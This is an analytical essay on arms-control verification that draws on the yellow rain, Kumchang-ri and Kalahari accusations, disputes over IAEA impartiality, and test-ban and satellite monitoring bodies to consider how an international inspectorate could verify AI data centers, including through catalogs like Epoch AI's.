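A rival's accusation can be wrong and a denial can be true, though neither was the case with Sverdlovsk or Krasnoyarsk. In 1981, while Moscow was still denying the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the United States made another accusation about Soviet weapons that was probably wrong, even though it had laboratory results to support it.

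### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia. Laotian and Vietnamese forces had allegedly used them against the Hmong, a highland people who had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War, and against Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Refugees in Thailand described aircraft that released a sticky yellow rain, after which people vomited, bled and died. Two official American reports covered some 400 alleged attacks, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). Refugees handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimeters wide. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding trichothecenes, a family of fungal poisons, in several such samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

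*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that American intelligence agencies called the case "thoroughly convincing" in February 1982. A month earlier, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory, had examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials then suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs, which one analyst called a "very clever, clever mixture".

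Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on one leaf, which would be very unlikely in a manufactured weapon. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. When Thomas Seeley, a biologist who had studied the region's wild honeybees, heard a description of the spots, he said they were bee droppings. In Thailand in March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over at least an acre in a few minutes. The bees were flying too high to see easily. Chinese scientists had published an article describing the same thing in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu thought aircraft were spraying them with poison, but Western investigators didn't hear about it until 1983.

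Bee droppings didn't explain the laboratory results. The highest reading, 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, came from a sample of material that an aircraft had allegedly sprayed near Phu Bia, a mountain in Laos. The US Army's laboratory and Porton Down tested portions of the same sample and found no T-2, although they should have been able to detect a few parts per million. The Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish government laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with larger quantities of the same poisons for years, so it could have contaminated its own samples.

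Defenders of the charge replied that the poison had broken down before the government laboratories looked for it. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappeared from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But rapid breakdown would make the positive results harder to believe, because the Minnesota laboratory received its best sample seven months after the alleged attack. The blood tests have a similar problem, because refugees usually took weeks to reach Thailand, and an Army experiment on monkeys found that a blood test could detect T-2 poisoning for only about six hours.

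The laboratory reported trichothecenes in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. According to an internal military report from 1987, it also reported them in 24 of 146 people (16%) whose samples were meant for comparison. If both figures are right, a positive test had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which would raise someone's belief that an attack had occurred from 5% to only 11%. Differences in diet might explain part of the gap between the two groups.

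The interviews were also unreliable. Early American interviewers spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and asked leading questions such as "Where were you when it happened?" Tucker notes that many refugees hoped for asylum in the West, so they had a reason to give the answers officials seemed to want. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments began checking the stories in November 1983. One man who had earlier described attacks he saw "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A Hmong commander had lived for eight years at Phu Bia, the area where most of the attacks in Laos were alleged to have happened, and had never seen any sign of one there. The team also investigated 36 suspected new attacks over seven months and found no clear medical evidence of any. The US government never publicly acknowledged these findings, which Meselson and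 Robinson took from declassified telegrams.

United Nations experts investigated too, but Laos and Vietnam wouldn't let them in, so they interviewed refugees in other countries. Two Hmong refugees said yellow powder had fallen on them two weeks earlier, but their skin trouble was a fungal infection at least three months old. The U.S. State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces the experts' conclusion that they could not call the allegations proven, but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical "in some instances". ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) says the UN found the accusations false, which goes further than the experts did.

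In 2001, Tucker still thought it was a mystery whether some chemical weapon had been used. Reports of attacks came from separate war zones, often matched known military operations, and became much rarer in 1983. Meselson and Robinson think that disease, explosions, smoke and tear gas explain the injuries. They have the better case, because hundreds of attacks should have left some unexploded chemical rockets or shells, and nobody ever produced one. The CIA also questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers without learning of any such weapons. More careful interviewers arrived in 1983, at the same time as the reports declined. Even so, the United States has never withdrawn the charge.

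Some critics accused the Reagan administration of inventing the accusation to justify new American chemical weapons. But several of the analysts behind it still believed it twenty years later, so a penalty for deliberate lying probably wouldn't have stopped them. Allied governments weren't a reliable check either. A British minister declared full support for the American position in December 1982, eleven months after Britain's own scientist had seen the pollen.

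### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear weapons program. Four years later, American officials suspected that it was building a secret underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, 40 km northwest of its main nuclear complex, according to the Arms Control Association. Quinones, who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy. He pointed out that North Korea put all kinds of things underground, and he recommended looking inside the site before drawing conclusions.

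It took the Americans a while to get inside the site. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that two days of talks in November 1998 failed. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said it used the site to store food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. It eventually accepted food aid instead and received 600,000 tons, worth about the same amount.

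A team of 14 Americans visited the site from May 20 to 22, 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found large, unfinished, empty tunnels. Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) records that a second team found the tunnels still empty a year later. When reporters asked whether North Korea might have fooled the first team, the State Department's spokesman denied that there had been any deception, according to the Acronym Institute.

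American intelligence had correctly identified a very large excavation, but the visitors found no sign that it was a nuclear site. They couldn't rule out that North Korea had once planned to put a reactor there, or that it might do so later, which is why Washington had negotiated the right to return. The inspectors came from the country that had made the accusation, and a finding that contradicts the inspectors' own government is easier to believe. This applies only partly here, because the Clinton administration wanted to preserve the 1994 agreement, and finding the tunnel empty helped it do so.

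North Korea could hardly have removed every trace of a reactor in the six months between the failed talks and the visit. The Americans would have learned much less if they had been looking for chips, which are far easier to move. Paying for access also sets an awkward precedent, because a poor country could profit by building underground sites that look suspicious.

### The Soviet warning about the Kalahari

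In early August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa, and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new country from getting the bomb (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). A Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert about a week earlier, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. The Soviets also warned Britain, France and West Germany.

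Washington had good reasons to be suspicious. The U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) records that Moscow issued a press statement at the same time as its private message, and that the Soviet news agency soon alleged that the United States, Israel and NATO countries were helping South Africa build the bomb. A conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on August 22. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), which summarizes a British government file, also notes the timing.

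In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, Christopher (1977) sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev on August 10. The draft said the United States had "no evidence" that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that Washington could form its own judgment. Three days later, in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) told the acting secretary of state that South Africa had probably built an underground test site, as the Soviets claimed. Later that month, officials told the press that American satellite photographs showed a testing tower and other structures needed for a test (Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*). According to History News Network, the Americans seem to have had similar images already. If so, the tip may have helped mainly by letting analysts know which pictures to examine.

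The State Department planned to ask South Africa for an inspection. The United States and France were South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, so Secretary of State Cyrus Vance suggested to the French foreign minister bringing in Canada or the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose findings would look less suspect (U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977)). Farley expected South Africa to refuse if the site really was for nuclear tests, and thought its consent would "undoubtedly" mean that the site had some other purpose. He was willing to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, if it accepted international safeguards and promised not to test. Washington was less flexible about the Krasnoyarsk radar a decade later.

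South Africa denied everything, but no test followed. According to an archive's note to a CIA study of the country's uranium enrichment, American and Soviet protests forced the site to shut. The weapons program continued, and in 1993 South Africa's president revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s, as Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*. The purpose of the site also took time to settle. About eight months after the discovery, American intelligence analysts were "still far from certain" what South Africa was doing, according to the memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*.

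The tip worked largely because Washington could check it within days using its own satellites, so it didn't have to decide whether to trust Brezhnev. It also helped that neither superpower wanted South Africa to have the bomb. Moscow may have enjoyed embarrassing the West, but it also needed Washington's help, because the United States had far more influence over South Africa. And because the tip accused a third country, Washington could confirm it without admitting to a violation of its own.

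A similar tip about AI might be a Chinese warning to Washington about a hidden data center in a country that neither government controls. An American accusation against China would be harder to handle, because China would already know the truth and the United States would have to convince somebody else. An inspectorate with no satellite images would have to ask the accuser for coordinates, as Washington did on August 10.

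### What separated the true tip from the others

| | Yellow rain | Kumchang-ri | Kalahari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Spotted leaves and blood samples of uncertain origin | A real tunnel with an unknown purpose | Structures suited to a nuclear test |
| Independent means of checking | Laboratories could retest samples, but UN experts couldn't visit the alleged attack sites | None until North Korea allowed a visit | American satellites |
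| What the accuser could gain | A propaganda victory and support for new chemical weapons | For critics of the 1994 agreement, a reason to abandon it | A propaganda victory and help in stopping a South African bomb |
| Result | Probably false | An empty tunnel | A test site |

The accuser's motives don't help much in telling the accusations that failed from the tip that held up, because someone on the accusing side stood to gain in every case. An inspector who ignored every tip from a government with something to gain would also have ignored the Kalahari tip, which held up.

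Physical evidence is more useful, but only if others can establish where it came from and rule out innocent explanations. The yellow spots were physical evidence, as was the soil sample that the United States used to justify bombing a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998. The sample reportedly contained an ingredient of nerve gas, but Tucker points out that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result and nobody had taken comparison samples to rule out a pesticide. Similarly, if A produced a chip and said it came from the smelter, inspectors would need delivery records or a visit to confirm the connection.

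Independent means of checking made the biggest difference. Washington had them in 1977 and got an answer in days. The yellow rain dispute lasted for years, partly because neutral investigators could not visit the sites of the alleged attacks.

### Why the cases don't give a success rate

The United States also accused Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction, invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. With Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk, that makes six accusations, three of them substantially true. Six cases are too few to show what share of such accusations are true. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 88%.

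These cases aren't a random sample. Historians can judge an accusation only if something eventually settles it, which in these cases was a change of government, a visit, an invasion or the opening of secret files. Other tips may never become public, such as a correct one that leads a country to quietly dismantle something, or a false one that the recipient checks and discards. Famous mistakes also attract more study than routine successes.

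Washington made five of the six accusations and Beijing made none, so the cases provide almost no evidence about how accurate Chinese tips would be. Some of the accusations are also hard to classify as true or false. The Sverdlovsk accusation was right about the anthrax but wrong about several details. The tunnel at Kumchang-ri was empty, but American officials had mostly said they were suspicious, which was reasonable, and asked to look. Leaving out that one case would raise the share of true accusations from 50% to 60%.

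## The charge that inspectors serve Western intelligence

Some governments say that international inspectors work for Western intelligence agencies, knowingly or not. The usual target is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly building them. The suspicion has some historical basis, since American intelligence used UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. An AI inspectorate that got most of its tips from the United States could expect the same charge.

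The Non-Aligned Movement often features in this argument, but its official statements are surprisingly mild. NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* lists 121 members, most of them developing countries. In its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered in April, the movement expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA" and rejected attempts by any state to politicize the agency's work. It used similar words in September 2012, according to KUNA's *NAM reiterates confidence in IAEA's application of NPT safeguards*. Iran's ambassador read out that earlier statement because Iran held the movement's presidency at the time.

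The movement doesn't just repeat what Iran wants, either. Taipei Times (2008) reported, citing American officials who had obtained both versions, that members had deleted a phrase affirming Iran's right to make nuclear fuel from a draft. But because 121 governments have to agree on a text, they will probably choose wording that none of them objects to, so some members may be much angrier than the statements suggest.

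The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) complains of leaks of confidential information from the agency and asks for factual, technical reporting. The movement's *Verification* (2025) calls on all states to avoid "any pressure or interference" in the agency's work. Russia, which is not a member of the movement, and Iran, which is, go much further. Together, the critics claim that tips come from a few states, that the accused can't examine them, that politics determines who gets inspected, and that the accusers' allies escape scrutiny.

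### Who sends the tips, and who can read them

The IAEA doesn't publish who sends it tips, so outsiders can't count them. Its fullest reply to the critics, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), calls third-party information "a very small part" of what the agency has. By comparison, governments send the agency about 700,000 accounting entries a year on their own nuclear material.

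This comparison isn't very reassuring, because the 700,000 entries describe material that governments have declared. None would mention a secret plant, so a single tip could affect the search for such a plant more than all the entries combined.

In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency said that more than ten countries had given it information about Iran's suspected weapons work, but that over a thousand pages of documents had come from one country. Governments that share their intercepts, as the United States and Britain do, also aren't independent sources.

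The movement's best example is Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States didn't tell the agency what it knew until the following April. By the time inspectors arrived, Syria had cleared the wreckage. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2020), the members were still asking the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, to remember how the case had reached the agency. The complaint was fair, but the agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor.

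The claim that the accused can't examine the evidence is mostly right. In 2008, the agency said it didn't have permission to give Iran copies of many of the documents it was asking Iran to explain. It replies that it always approaches the country concerned first, and that this usually resolves the matter. It also says that some tips have proved not credible and others accurate. This suggests it doesn't believe everything it receives, but it gives no numbers, so nobody can work out how often its sources are wrong.

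Russia proposed a drastic remedy in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014). The agency would have to disclose the origin of any outside information it uses, defend that information in open debate, and accept tips only if governments send them officially and openly. This would give the accused a real chance to answer, but it would probably also stop country A from passing on anything it had learned from the engineer in the smelter. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors need such information because national agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. A right of reply that protected the source might satisfy part of Russia's demand.

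Berdennikov also warned that intelligence services could use inspectors to check their own information, and so turn the agency's inspection department "into their branch". For example, A could send a tip it only half believed to find out what B kept in the smelter. This would work only if A learned what the inspectors saw, so the movement's complaint about leaks matters. The agency says it keeps inspection data on a separate network and shows it only to staff who need it. These precautions are sensible but can't prove that nothing gets out. The movement was still complaining about leaks eleven years later.

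### The dispute over the state-level concept

For decades, the agency decided how often to inspect each plant based on the plant's type and the amount and quality of its nuclear material, so identical plants in two countries got the same treatment. This made favoritism difficult, but it didn't help inspectors find undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq that routine inspections had missed.

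The agency then began to plan inspections using everything it knew about a country, including news reports, satellite images and tips. Since 2004, it has called this the state-level concept. Two countries with identical plants can so get different numbers of visits. By 2014, the agency had plans tailored to each of 53 countries. All of them had accepted the "additional protocol", an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material in any of them.

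Russia attacked the concept so fiercely at a Board meeting in June 2012 that some of those present described "a state of profound shock", according to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012). Most of the people Hibbs, a nuclear analyst, asked thought Russia's real grievance was its relationship with the West. They mentioned Syria, Libya, the American withdrawal from the missile-defense treaty, and a fear that the agency would base findings on intelligence and that the United States would then use those findings to justify military action.

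Russia also objected to the concept itself. It wanted a list of the factors that would make the agency treat one country differently from another, and it wanted the Board rather than the staff to approve the concept. Carnegie Endowment (2014) mentions other doubts about whether the agency could vet so much data, and questions about whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere.

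The agency's first explanation, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), produced more questions than it settled. Its staff held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 and then issued the longer document. That September, the agency's General Conference, in which every member has a seat, adopted a resolution by consensus. Between them, the document and the resolution gave these assurances:

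- The concept creates no new rights or obligations for countries or for the agency.
- The agency will not use it to get access that only the additional protocol allows.
- Political considerations will play no part in how the agency treats a country.
- Inspectors will still concentrate on accounting for nuclear material and checking it on site.
- A country must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures on its territory.

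The assurances ended the open fight, and the Non-Aligned Movement still relies on them. Its *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* repeats them, and its 2025 paper quotes the one about agreement. Russia accepted the assurances but wasn't satisfied. A month after the resolution, Berdennikov complained that two of the agency's six factors, how well a country cooperates and the agency's experience there, were subjective.

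The agency says it judges both factors from facts, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get visas. Each side has a point, because anyone can count late reports but deciding how much they matter takes judgment. An AI inspectorate could publish a rule, such as one extra visit for every late report. That would make favoritism easier to spot, but a cheat would also know exactly how many extra visits to expect for each delay.

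Berdennikov also feared that the agency would reward political loyalty. The tailored plans did allow fewer inspections in some cases, and many of the 53 countries were American allies. But Cuba was also on the list, which would be odd if the agency were rewarding loyalty to Washington.

### Do the accusers' allies escape?

The Non-Aligned Movement's longest-running grievance is Israel. Its *Application of IAEA safeguards in the Middle East* (2021) notes that Israel is the only country in the region outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA can therefore inspect only the few items in Israel that a narrower agreement covers. The movement also wants the five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers to accept full inspections. They now choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection.

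These exemptions are real, but treaties created them, not the agency's staff. They also apply to Russia and China. India and Pakistan, which belong to the movement and have nuclear weapons, are outside the treaty too.

South Korea is a better test because it had accepted full inspections. It enriched a tiny amount of uranium with a laser and failed to report this to the agency, but the Board never found it in breach. Hibbs heard that Russia considered this a double standard, and some Western experts agreed. Many of them added that South Korea's offense was minor compared with Iran's record of deception. That would justify a milder response to South Korea, but it doesn't explain why the Board made no finding. This looks like favoritism by the Board rather than by the inspectors, who had reported the work.

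### Iran's accusations since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, with 19 of the 35 members in favor. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. That November, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of "instrumentalizing the agency". Najafi (2026) made the case most fully in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, after a second round of American and Israeli attacks earlier that year.

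Najafi, Iran's ambassador, said that the attackers had used the Board's votes to justify their attacks. This is easier to support than the claim that the inspectors were helping them. Israel can't have planned the first attack in the day after the vote, so the vote didn't lead to the plan, but it may have made the attack easier to defend in public.

Najafi also said the agency couldn't "express a simple concern" about the attacks. But its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the same June 2026 meeting that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", according to the IAEA (2026). Najafi's complaint applies better to the Board, if its November 2025 resolution omitted the attacks, as he said.

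According to Najafi, Iran has 3% of the world's nuclear facilities but accounted for more than 72% of the agency's verification work in countries that have accepted full inspections without applying the additional protocol. The 72% covers only that group, which leaves out Japan, Germany, Canada and most other countries with large nuclear industries. Iran is in the group because it stopped applying the protocol in 2021. It also had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That stockpile would have brought a lot of inspectors even under the old plant-by-plant rules that Russia preferred.

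Najafi added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. That defense covers only what Iran had declared, and the dispute was partly about what it hadn't. In 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles, which supported the accusation even though it came from a government deeply hostile to Iran.

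Western governments defend the agency. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States blamed Iran for failing to address the agency's concerns credibly. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025) praised the agency's staff as independent and impartial. Their support isn't strong evidence of the agency's independence, since Iran says the agency serves these same governments.

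An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access took effect on July 2, 2025. In September, Grossi told the Board that the agency had repeatedly contacted Iran about its concerns (IAEA, 2025). Some inspections followed, but the agency stopped all its fieldwork in Iran in February 2026. In June, the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium stockpile (Euronews, *UN nuclear watchdog demands stockpile 'information' from Iran*, 2026). Iran's mission in Vienna asked how anyone could trust an agency "instrumentalised by warmongers" (Dawn, *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities*, 2026).

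By November 2026, Iran, China and Russia were jointly saying that inspections could fully resume only if the attacks and threats stopped and Iran received credible assurances that they wouldn't recur, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end*, 2026). That month, Press TV's *IAEA’s politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy had called the agency increasingly partial.

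The movement didn't endorse this. In its April 2026 statement, issued after both rounds of attacks on one of its members, it called any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a grave violation of international law and expressed full confidence in the agency.

Data centers, like enrichment plants, can't be moved to avoid a missile. If governments came to believe that air strikes follow inspectors' findings, even an innocent government might keep inspectors out to avoid revealing the layout of its buildings.

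### How true tips can lead to unfair inspections

The charge against the agency mixes up three kinds of bias. A source is biased if it invents or exaggerates tips, or reports only on its enemies. Selection is biased if inspectors look harder at one country than at another just as likely to be cheating. Judgment is biased if inspectors, or the governments that vote on their reports, draw different conclusions from similar evidence.

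The Tehran warehouse shows why it helps to separate biased sources, biased selection and biased judgment. Israel was a biased source, but its tip held up. Iran could still complain about selection, because no inspector can take samples at Israel's reactor at Dimona. South Korea is the best evidence of biased judgment. In 2003, however, the agency told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, a story Washington had relied on in its case for war, were fake. This is the best evidence that the agency's judgment is not biased.

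The selection of sites can be biased even if nobody lies. Suppose the United States and China have each hidden ten data centers. American agencies find six of the Chinese sites, and Chinese agencies find two of the American ones. Both governments report everything they find, and the inspectors visit every reported site and judge it fairly. They confirm six Chinese violations and two American ones, so China looks three times as guilty although both countries cheated equally.

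If the inspectors knew that American agencies find 60% of hidden sites and Chinese agencies find 20%, they could correct for it:

6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10

Both governments are unlikely to reveal these percentages, and they may not know them. Penalties for false tips wouldn't help, because no tip was false. Russia's disclosure rule wouldn't help either, because China could examine the evidence for all six sites and find it correct. The inspectors would have to find more of the American sites themselves or get better tips about them.

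### If China sent tips too

China is not a main target of nuclear inspections, because it is one of the five recognized nuclear powers, but it has sided with the accused. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, Li (2026) said that China had joined a statement with Russia and Iran, and blamed the American and Israeli strikes for obstructing inspections. Under an AI agreement, China would be one of the two main targets. If Washington supplied nearly all the tips, Beijing could repeat Iran's complaint almost unchanged, and far more governments would have to take it seriously.

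If China were also a main source of tips, it would be hard to argue that the inspectors served Western intelligence. Selection would also be fairer. In the example, if Chinese agencies found five American sites instead of two, the inspectors would confirm six violations in one country and five in the other. American and Chinese tips about the same building in a third country would also corroborate each other well.

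China might also change its mind about secrecy. A government that only receives accusations has good reason to want sources disclosed, but it would want inspectors to protect the source of a tip if that source were its own engineer inside an American data center.

Each government could still threaten to stop sending tips if the inspectors found against it. That threat would be less serious with two main sources than with one, because the inspectors would still have the other.

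Smaller countries might be worse off. If the United States and China feared retaliation, they might avoid accusing each other and send tips about third countries that host data centers, such as Malaysia. Each would probably also protect its friends, so a country on good terms with both might never be reported, while one on bad terms with both could be reported by both. According to NTI, the movement's founders wanted to keep members from becoming "pawns in the struggles between the major powers", and this would give members a new reason to complain. The inspectors could reduce the problem by reserving a fixed share of their visits for the United States and China, regardless of the tips they received.

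## Giving an inspectorate its own analysts

An inspectorate that can find some hidden sites by itself is harder to steer with selective tips, and harder to accuse of working for whoever sends it the most tips. It can be more independent if its own staff do more of the work.

| Degree of independence | What the body does itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors | Collects data through a network built for it | The nuclear test-ban organization |
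| Own purchases | Buys images and records, then interprets them | The IAEA's satellite-image analysts |
| Own analysis | Interprets data that governments hand over | UNSCOM, for which the United States flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq |
| Own judgment only | Decides whether to believe other people's findings | The IAEA's Board of Governors |

The scale describes where a body gets its information, not whether it can reach a verdict. The test-ban organization has its own sensors, but under its treaty the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The Board can find a country in breach even though it has no sensors or analysts.

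### France's satellite agency

In 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the satellites that could take images sharp enough to check an arms agreement. That May, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed that the United Nations set up an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. The agency would have become more independent in three stages, first interpreting images from other countries' satellites, then receiving data directly through its own ground stations, and finally operating its own satellites.

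As Dorn recounts in *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987), the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, with the United States and the Soviet bloc among the 18 abstentions. Of the 38 governments that sent in their views, only the United States and Cuba disapproved. The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would never agree on who made decisions or who could see the data, that the agency would cost too much, and that the parties to an agreement could check it best themselves. One government replied that other countries were uneasy because only two countries could check each other.

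In 1982, the Assembly voted 126 to 9 to ask for practical arrangements, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. It objected that the agency would monitor countries without being tied to any disarmament agreement. The Secretary-General reported in 1983 that the Assembly would have to choose a process and a legal framework. By 1987, the Assembly had not formally taken up the proposal again.

The plan's obvious weakness was that its first stage needed images from the two superpowers, the governments that least wanted it. Eight of the supporters told the UN that they hoped the superpowers would cooperate. Romania suggested that the most heavily armed countries lend the agency satellites free of charge.

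An AI inspectorate would avoid the Soviet objection because it would exist to check a particular agreement. It could also buy the kind of images that were secret in 1978. But the United States also objected that interpreting an image may require information from many other sources. That objection still holds, and it applies to images of the smelter.

### A network built before its treaty

Seismologists had more success than France, partly because they started with experiments. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts. Governments nominated its members, who designed and tested a system for sharing earthquake recordings instead of negotiating a treaty.

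In the first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries sent one another measurements over the world's weather-reporting network. A second trial, in 1991, exchanged full recordings, and a third began in 1995 with a prototype data center near Washington. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, who had started work in 1994, therefore had a tested design to draw on.

The treaty isn't in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its provisional organization in Vienna already runs the network, with roughly 300 staff and about $130 million a year. The network is designed to have 321 monitoring stations, most of which now work. Some record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The data center in Vienna processes the data and sends member states both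 the raw data and its analysis.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with that test.

Shared recordings can also clear an innocent country. In August 1997, American officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists, some of them using data from the prototype network, placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. That November, the CIA said the event had not been a nuclear explosion.

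The network is less useful for very small events. In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. China denied it. The test-ban organization said it had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, far below the size its network can reliably detect, which is equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. It couldn't tell what had caused them, so its data could neither support the accusation nor rule it out.

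A monitoring body can depend on host countries even for data from its own sensors, because those countries operate the stations. In August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a Russian naval test range. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary.

An AI inspectorate couldn't copy the network, because a data center's heat is hard to notice from the next town, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away. The experts' trials would be easier to copy. American and Chinese specialists could separately try to list every large data center in a third country that agreed to take part, then compare lists. They wouldn't need a treaty to do this, and both governments would learn how good the methods were before having to rely on them.

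### What the IAEA buys and reads

The IAEA set up a satellite-imagery unit in the early 2000s, soon after companies began selling pictures sharp enough to show individual buildings. The unit is a small part of an inspection program that costs roughly €150 million a year from the agency's regular budget. Other analysts at the agency read scientific papers, news reports and trade data.

The imagery matters most where inspectors can't go. North Korea expelled them in April 2009, and since then the agency has watched the country's main nuclear complex mostly in satellite images. Steam from a building or warm water flowing into the river suggests that a reactor is running, but the agency says in its reports that it can't confirm this without access.

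Analysts can also find leads in published research. In 2004, the agency's analysts noticed that scientists at Egypt's atomic energy authority had published papers describing work that Egypt hadn't reported. Inspectors followed up and found undeclared experiments with small amounts of nuclear material. The agency didn't need a tip from a foreign intelligence service, though the scientists presumably weren't trying to hide anything.

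### Epoch AI's catalog as a working model

Epoch AI already does much of what an AI inspectorate's analysts would do. By late November 2026, its catalog had grown to 96 sites, which together could supply 15.1 GW to their computing equipment.

A news story may give only a data center's rough location. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

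The researchers then look for documents. An American site's application for an air-quality permit may list every backup generator, name the owner and include a blueprint. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements also help. The researchers use free European satellite images to follow construction, and buy sharper ones from companies such as Vantor and Airbus to count the cooling units.

Finally, they compare estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of how much power each building could draw, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Six estimates within 40% of each other are more convincing than one precise number, although some of them may rest on the same assumption.

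Chinese sites leave fewer documents, but they do leave some. Epoch AI learned from a local government announcement that the final construction filing for one building at the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was completed around September 23, 2026. Allowing three months to install servers, Epoch AI estimated that the building would be running by late December.

The catalog has gaps that would matter to an inspectorate:

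- Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An analyst looking for cooling equipment could miss it even though nobody is hiding it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.
- Many local governments don't put permits online.
- The owner of a building may be known while the company renting its chips is secret.
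- Analysts elsewhere would struggle to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.

Each additional site also adds less coverage. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing. Ten more sites raised that share by only about two percentage points, partly because the world's total was also growing.

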